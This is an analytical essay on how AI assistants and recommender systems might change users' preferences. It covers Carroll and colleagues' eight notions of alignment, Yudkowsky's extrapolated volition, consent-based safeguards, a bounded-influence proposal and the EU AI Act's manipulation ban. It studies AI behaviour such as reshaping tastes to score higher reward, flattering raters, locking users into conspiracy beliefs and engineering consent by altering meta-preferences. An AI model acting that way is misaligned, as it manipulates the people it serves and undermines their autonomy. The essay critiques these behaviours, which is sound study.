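Suppose Omar rates an evening with a novel at 10 and an evening of quiz videos at 2. If his assistant leaves him alone for two evenings, he reads on both. It could instead spend the first evening changing his tastes, which gives him nothing he values, and show him quiz videos on the second, when he would rate the videos at 30 and a novel at 1.

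| Who scores the plan | Left alone | Influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Omar as he was at the start | 10 + 10 = 20 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Omar as he is on each evening | 10 + 10 = 20 | 0 + 30 = 30 |
| Omar after the change | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 30 = 30 |

The original Omar would much rather be left alone, but the changed Omar is very glad he wasn't. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. Pettigrew's weighted average would give an answer here, but only after someone had chosen the weights.

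We can't tell from the scores which Omar to follow. If A were drinking alone and B were singing in a choir, the scores would be the same, but many of us would want the assistant to influence him. Carroll and colleagues found that changing the story in one of their own examples could make the same influence seem desirable. A formula that uses only the scores gives the same answer for both stories, so it will probably get one of them wrong.

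### Eight notions of alignment

Alignment means getting AI systems to act according to people's preferences or values. The table lists the eight notions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compare, and the plan for Omar that follows from each.

| Notion | Whose ratings count | Plan for Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leave alone |
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Influence |
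| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring all later steps | Leave alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Influence |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | Leave alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but only under plans that don't affect how her ratings develop | Leave alone |
| Privileged reward | One set of ratings chosen as correct | Depends on the set |
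| ParetoUD | Every set of ratings she could come to have | Leave alone |

Initial reward protects Omar, but it can also trap people. In one of the paper's examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the AI shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist who wants more. An assistant that follows his initial ratings won't show him any. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when he started using it, the assistant will keep him one, and will draw him back in if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They think developers may cause it by learning a user's preferences once and then training an AI to satisfy them over long conversations.

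An assistant that follows someone's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. By his initial ratings, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

**The person at each moment.** Real-time reward has the opposite fault, because an assistant can score higher by giving people preferences that are easier to satisfy. Suppose changing Omar's tastes took five evenings, none of which he enjoyed. Over *n* evenings, leaving him alone would score 10*n* and changing him would score 30(*n* − 5), so changing him would score higher if the assistant planned at least eight evenings ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the person's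 average rating would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, making the change scores higher under real-time reward over any long enough period. Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to using real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

A myopic assistant, which looks only one step ahead, would not sacrifice Omar's first evening. But some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets an immediate click but makes people trust the recommendations less, and only a system that looks further ahead would take that lost trust into account. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A myopic system would also be worse at anything that takes planning, such as teaching someone algebra.

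Final reward scores every step by the preferences the person has at the end. The argument for it is that people often judge better in hindsight, but it gives the AI even more freedom than real-time reward does to change them. In Bob's case, he rates the first conspiracy theory −100 at the time and each later one 100. Under real-time reward, which uses those ratings, influencing him produces a net gain only from the third step. Under final reward, it does so from the first, because the converted Bob approves of the first theory too. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance between final reward and the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers. This may help explain why chatbots flatter users, since flattery can win a rater's approval.

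Natural shifts reward lets people's preferences develop as they would have without the AI, which avoids some lock-in. But the AI still pushes Derek into poetry, because without it he would have kept wanting to be a poet. Constrained real-time reward rules out any influence on preferences, and in most of the paper's examples the only policy it allows is doing nothing.

Applying either notion also requires establishing what would have happened without the AI. Ashton and Franklin (2022) report in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that one earlier method defined a user's "natural" preferences as those she would develop if she saw random recommendations. Nobody's tastes normally develop that way. Ashton and Franklin also object that some people welcome a change in their preferences. One of the two dislikes mushrooms and wishes he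 didn't, and a system that refused to influence him would leave that dislike in place.

Privileged reward works only if someone can say which preferences are correct. Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD avoids that choice. It permits a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing in every cognitive state they could reach. From the permitted policies, it picks one for which no alternative would be rated higher in some states without being rated lower in others. If the assistant found a novel that Omar would rate at 12 and his changed self at 1, ParetoUD would recommend it. But if a person's possible selves disagree strongly, it may permit only inaction.

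Later work has addressed some of these faults. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, agree that ParetoUD is too cautious and propose limiting influence instead of forbidding it. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes in moral preference, which an AI should follow, from random inconsistency, which it should filter out, and suggests a different technique for each. It adds that developers must first understand what caused the change, which the statistics of a person's answers may not reveal.

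No later proposal removes the underlying disagreement between selves. Carroll and colleagues found a fault in every notion they considered, even after assuming that the AI already knew every reward function and how each could change, which observation alone could never establish. They suspect that no definitive answer exists, but they take some comfort that people help one another acceptably without one, as when a friend helps someone through a career change.

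### What people would want on reflection

The best-known candidate for a privileged standard is what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed this as the goal for a superintelligence in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He began with someone who must choose between two boxes. She picks box A because she thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense she wants box B, and Yudkowsky called this her volition.

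Yudkowsky then extended the idea to humanity. The AI would work out what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act only where those wishes converged. He named three problems with this extrapolation. It could end in many different places ("spread"), a person's extrapolated wishes could contradict one another ("muddle"), and the result could be hard to explain to her as she is now ("distance"). He also thought it should be easier for disagreement to block an action than for agreement to authorise one.

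A common objection is that people's conclusions may depend on the order in which they hear the arguments. Suppose Miriam has inherited some money and could help her brother buy a house or give it to a hospital abroad. If she first hears a strong argument that family comes first, a later appeal to strangers' needs will seem cold to her, but if she first hears that distance makes no moral difference, an appeal to family will seem selfish. She hears the same two arguments either way, so there is no single answer to what she would want after hearing both, and an AI that chose the order could often determine her conclusion.

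Yudkowsky's text contains a partial reply. Miriam's wishes about the money have a large spread, so the AI should leave that decision to her. It could still act on the wishes she reaches in every order, such as not dying of an infection. This is sensible, but the AI may then be able to do little about how people should live, where order probably matters most. The proposal would then be cautious for much the same reason as ParetoUD.

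Another reply is to improve the procedure. Miriam could hear both arguments before forming a view, then return to the first after hearing the second. This would reduce the effect of order, but someone has to choose the procedure. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation itself to follow people's wishes about how to extrapolate, but those wishes could depend on order too.

A defender could also point out that the same thing happens in ordinary life. Miriam might have met either argument first by chance, and we would still call her eventual view her own. So path dependence doesn't make a conclusion inauthentic. But an AI, unlike chance, might have a stake in where she ends up. Picking the order at random would stop the AI from steering her, but it would also leave some of her deepest values to chance. Joe Carlsmith argued in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) that different ways of idealising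 a person can give different answers, with no further fact about which is right. At some point she may simply have to decide what to care about.

Reflection may be valuable in itself, not only for the answer it gives. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who work to acquire values they don't yet fully have, such as a student who takes a music class because she suspects there is more in music than she can hear. She can't fully explain why she is taking the class until she has learned to love music, and the value becomes hers through that learning. Callard was not writing about AI, but her account implies that a machine could tell the student what she would love after ten years of listening without giving her that love.

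This argument is more convincing about values than about facts. Miriam loses nothing important if an AI finds out for her how many patients the hospital treats. But if it also predicts how much she would care about those patients after years of thought, and spends her money accordingly, it has acted on a judgement she never made. She could instead treat the prediction as advice and see whether she can follow the reasoning. However, reflection takes time, and an AI that had to wait for everyone to finish could not act on anything urgent.

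### Asking before changing someone

Another approach is to regulate how preferences change, regardless of what they change into. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation. They draw on several existing standards. One treats influence as manipulative if it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. Another condemns "sludge", which makes it harder for people to do what is good for them or encourages them to defeat their own aims. A third allows influence that helps people pursue goals they already have, but not influence that changes those goals.

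These standards can conflict. The employer who moved the car park half a mile away made driving harder without giving the woman anything to reflect on, but he may have improved her health. And if no influence may change a person's ultimate goals, nobody may help her acquire new ones, even at her request. Franklin and colleagues identify what a rule should consider but leave the rule itself to later work.

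Ashton and Franklin would let the user decide. If a recommender system could predict how an item would change a person's preferences, it could ask for her consent before showing her the item, as film classifications warn viewers what a film contains. Omar's assistant might tell him that a week of these videos would probably make novels seem dull, and ask whether he wanted to continue. It could also show him its estimate of his tastes, so that he could say whether a sudden run of 1970s musicals reflects what he really likes.

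This would have protected the original Omar and still let the mushroom-hater change. Ashton and Franklin admit that a system could get around it by altering a person's meta-preferences first. The assistant might spend a month persuading Omar that open-minded people try every kind of entertainment, and then ask for his consent. If he said yes, the assistant would have engineered that consent by changing which preferences he wanted to have.

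One rule would bind the assistant to the meta-preferences Omar had when he first used it, but this would bring back lock-in. Someone brought up to distrust all new ideas could never get the assistant's help in becoming more open, even after years of regretting his upbringing. A better rule might let Omar's meta-preferences change but ignore any change the assistant caused. This would protect him only if somebody could tell the assistant's influence apart from the other influences in his life.

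### A proposal to govern how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran go further and treat the development of preferences as something for designers to control. Their model separates the person's beliefs from her preferences, and the AI's actions from the design of the interface, such as how it frames options. It divides preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals to identity and values. The AI tries to improve the person's wellbeing within five limits that Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences.

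| Limit | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The AI must not cause too much conflict between the layers |
| Reflective endorsement | The person must not regret the outcome too much at the end |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences must stay close to where they would have been under a baseline policy |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect her preferences must not be expected to grow |
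| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the AI is of what she wants, the more it must keep her options open |

Some of these limits would do little alone. Alice's assistant could achieve inner coherence by removing her concern for her health, since she would then feel no conflict over fast food. She would also endorse the result at the end, which is the same weakness that final reward has. Stopping the AI from changing the person who judges it therefore depends heavily on bounded influence.

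That limit compares the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy, *π*, with those under a baseline policy, *π*<sub>0</sub>:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E<sub>*π*</sub>[*θ*<sub>*t*</sub>], E<sub>*π*<sub>0</sub></sub>[*θ*<sub>*t*</sub>])

Here *d* measures the distance between the two. The distance may never exceed a maximum, δ<sub>max</sub>, and its sum over all periods may not exceed a budget, *B*. Suppose Omar's liking for quiz videos would stay at 20 out of 100 without the assistant, and that the budget for a year is 60. The assistant could keep his liking at 21 for all 52 weeks, which would use 52. Keeping it at 22 would use 104 and exceed the budget.

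Kanwal and Tran describe the maximum as a limit on the speed of change, but their definition limits how far Omar can be from the baseline at any time, however slowly he got there. This is useful because it would catch a gradual replacement of someone's values, even if they never changed much from one year to the next. A worse problem is that the formula compares averages. If the assistant were equally likely to raise Omar's liking by 20 points or lower it by 20, the average would stay at 20 and the measured influence on him would be zero, although he would certainly change. Measuring the distance from the baseline in each possible outcome, then averaging those distances, would fix this.

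Epistemic integrity improves on a ban on lying because it concerns what the person ends up believing. An AI like CelestAI that misled people with carefully selected truths would break the rule by increasing their errors. But the rule covers only factual error, not moral disagreement, so it would not stop an AI from changing what someone cares about while leaving her well informed.

The choice of baseline strongly affects how much influence an assistant is allowed. Kanwal and Tran suggest that an educational system might take a human tutor as its baseline, which would allow far more influence than doing nothing. They also accept that a baseline without intervention is inadequate for someone whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. They don't specify the baseline or the size of the limits, and they acknowledge that both involve moral choices. *A New Theory of Value for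 Post-AGI Economics* (2026) suggests flourishing as one test for making those choices. It says that flourishing requires commitments that are informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision, so it is not the same as satisfying a preference that an AI induced. An assistant could faithfully pursue Omar's stated goal and still harm him by gradually making it harder for him to change his mind.

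### The European Union's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act already prohibits some manipulation by AI. Article 5(1)(a), which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces as adopted in 2024, has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* break it down into four conditions, all of which must hold:

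1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so cause them to take one they would not otherwise have taken.
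4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to those people or to others.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies even if nobody intended the manipulation, and the guidelines say that it also covers a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that open and accurate persuasion remains lawful, even if it appeals to emotion. An earlier post in the same series reports that a year after the ban took effect, no authority had announced any action to enforce it or the Act's other prohibitions.

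In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticised a draft of the Act for covering behaviour but not preferences. An AI could distort someone's preferences without immediately affecting what she does, and the harmful behaviour might follow much later. They wanted the Act to prohibit AI systems that purposefully and materially manipulate or distort preferences. The text adopted in 2024 still refers only to behaviour.

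The Commission's guidelines address a small part of this criticism. They say that a technique can be subliminal if the person is unaware of its effects on how she forms her values and opinions. But this only widens the second condition. A regulator would still have to show that the technique distorted someone's behaviour and that significant harm was at least likely.

Suppose that over two years a companion app secretly makes a devoted father indifferent to his children. He then moves abroad without them, which he would not otherwise have done, and the children suffer serious harm. The company could argue that he knew all the facts when he decided to move and did what he wanted. The regulator would have to reply that changing what he cared about had impaired his ability to make an informed decision, and the Act's wording doesn't make clear whether that counts. If the app had instead given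 a vegetarian a taste for steak, the ban would probably not apply, even if the technique was subliminal, because she would have suffered no significant harm.

Adding preferences to the Act would close part of this gap. However, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman define a preference as any mental process that brings about a liking or disliking, which would include a taste for jazz picked up from a music app. The regulator would then have to distinguish the father's case from the jazz using the words "manipulate or distort", which the Act doesn't define. A narrower amendment could keep the requirement of significant harm and state that secretly changing what a person cares about can count as impairing his decision, even one he makes years later. The regulator would still need evidence of what the father wanted before he used the app, and the best record might be his conversations with the app, which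 the company holds.
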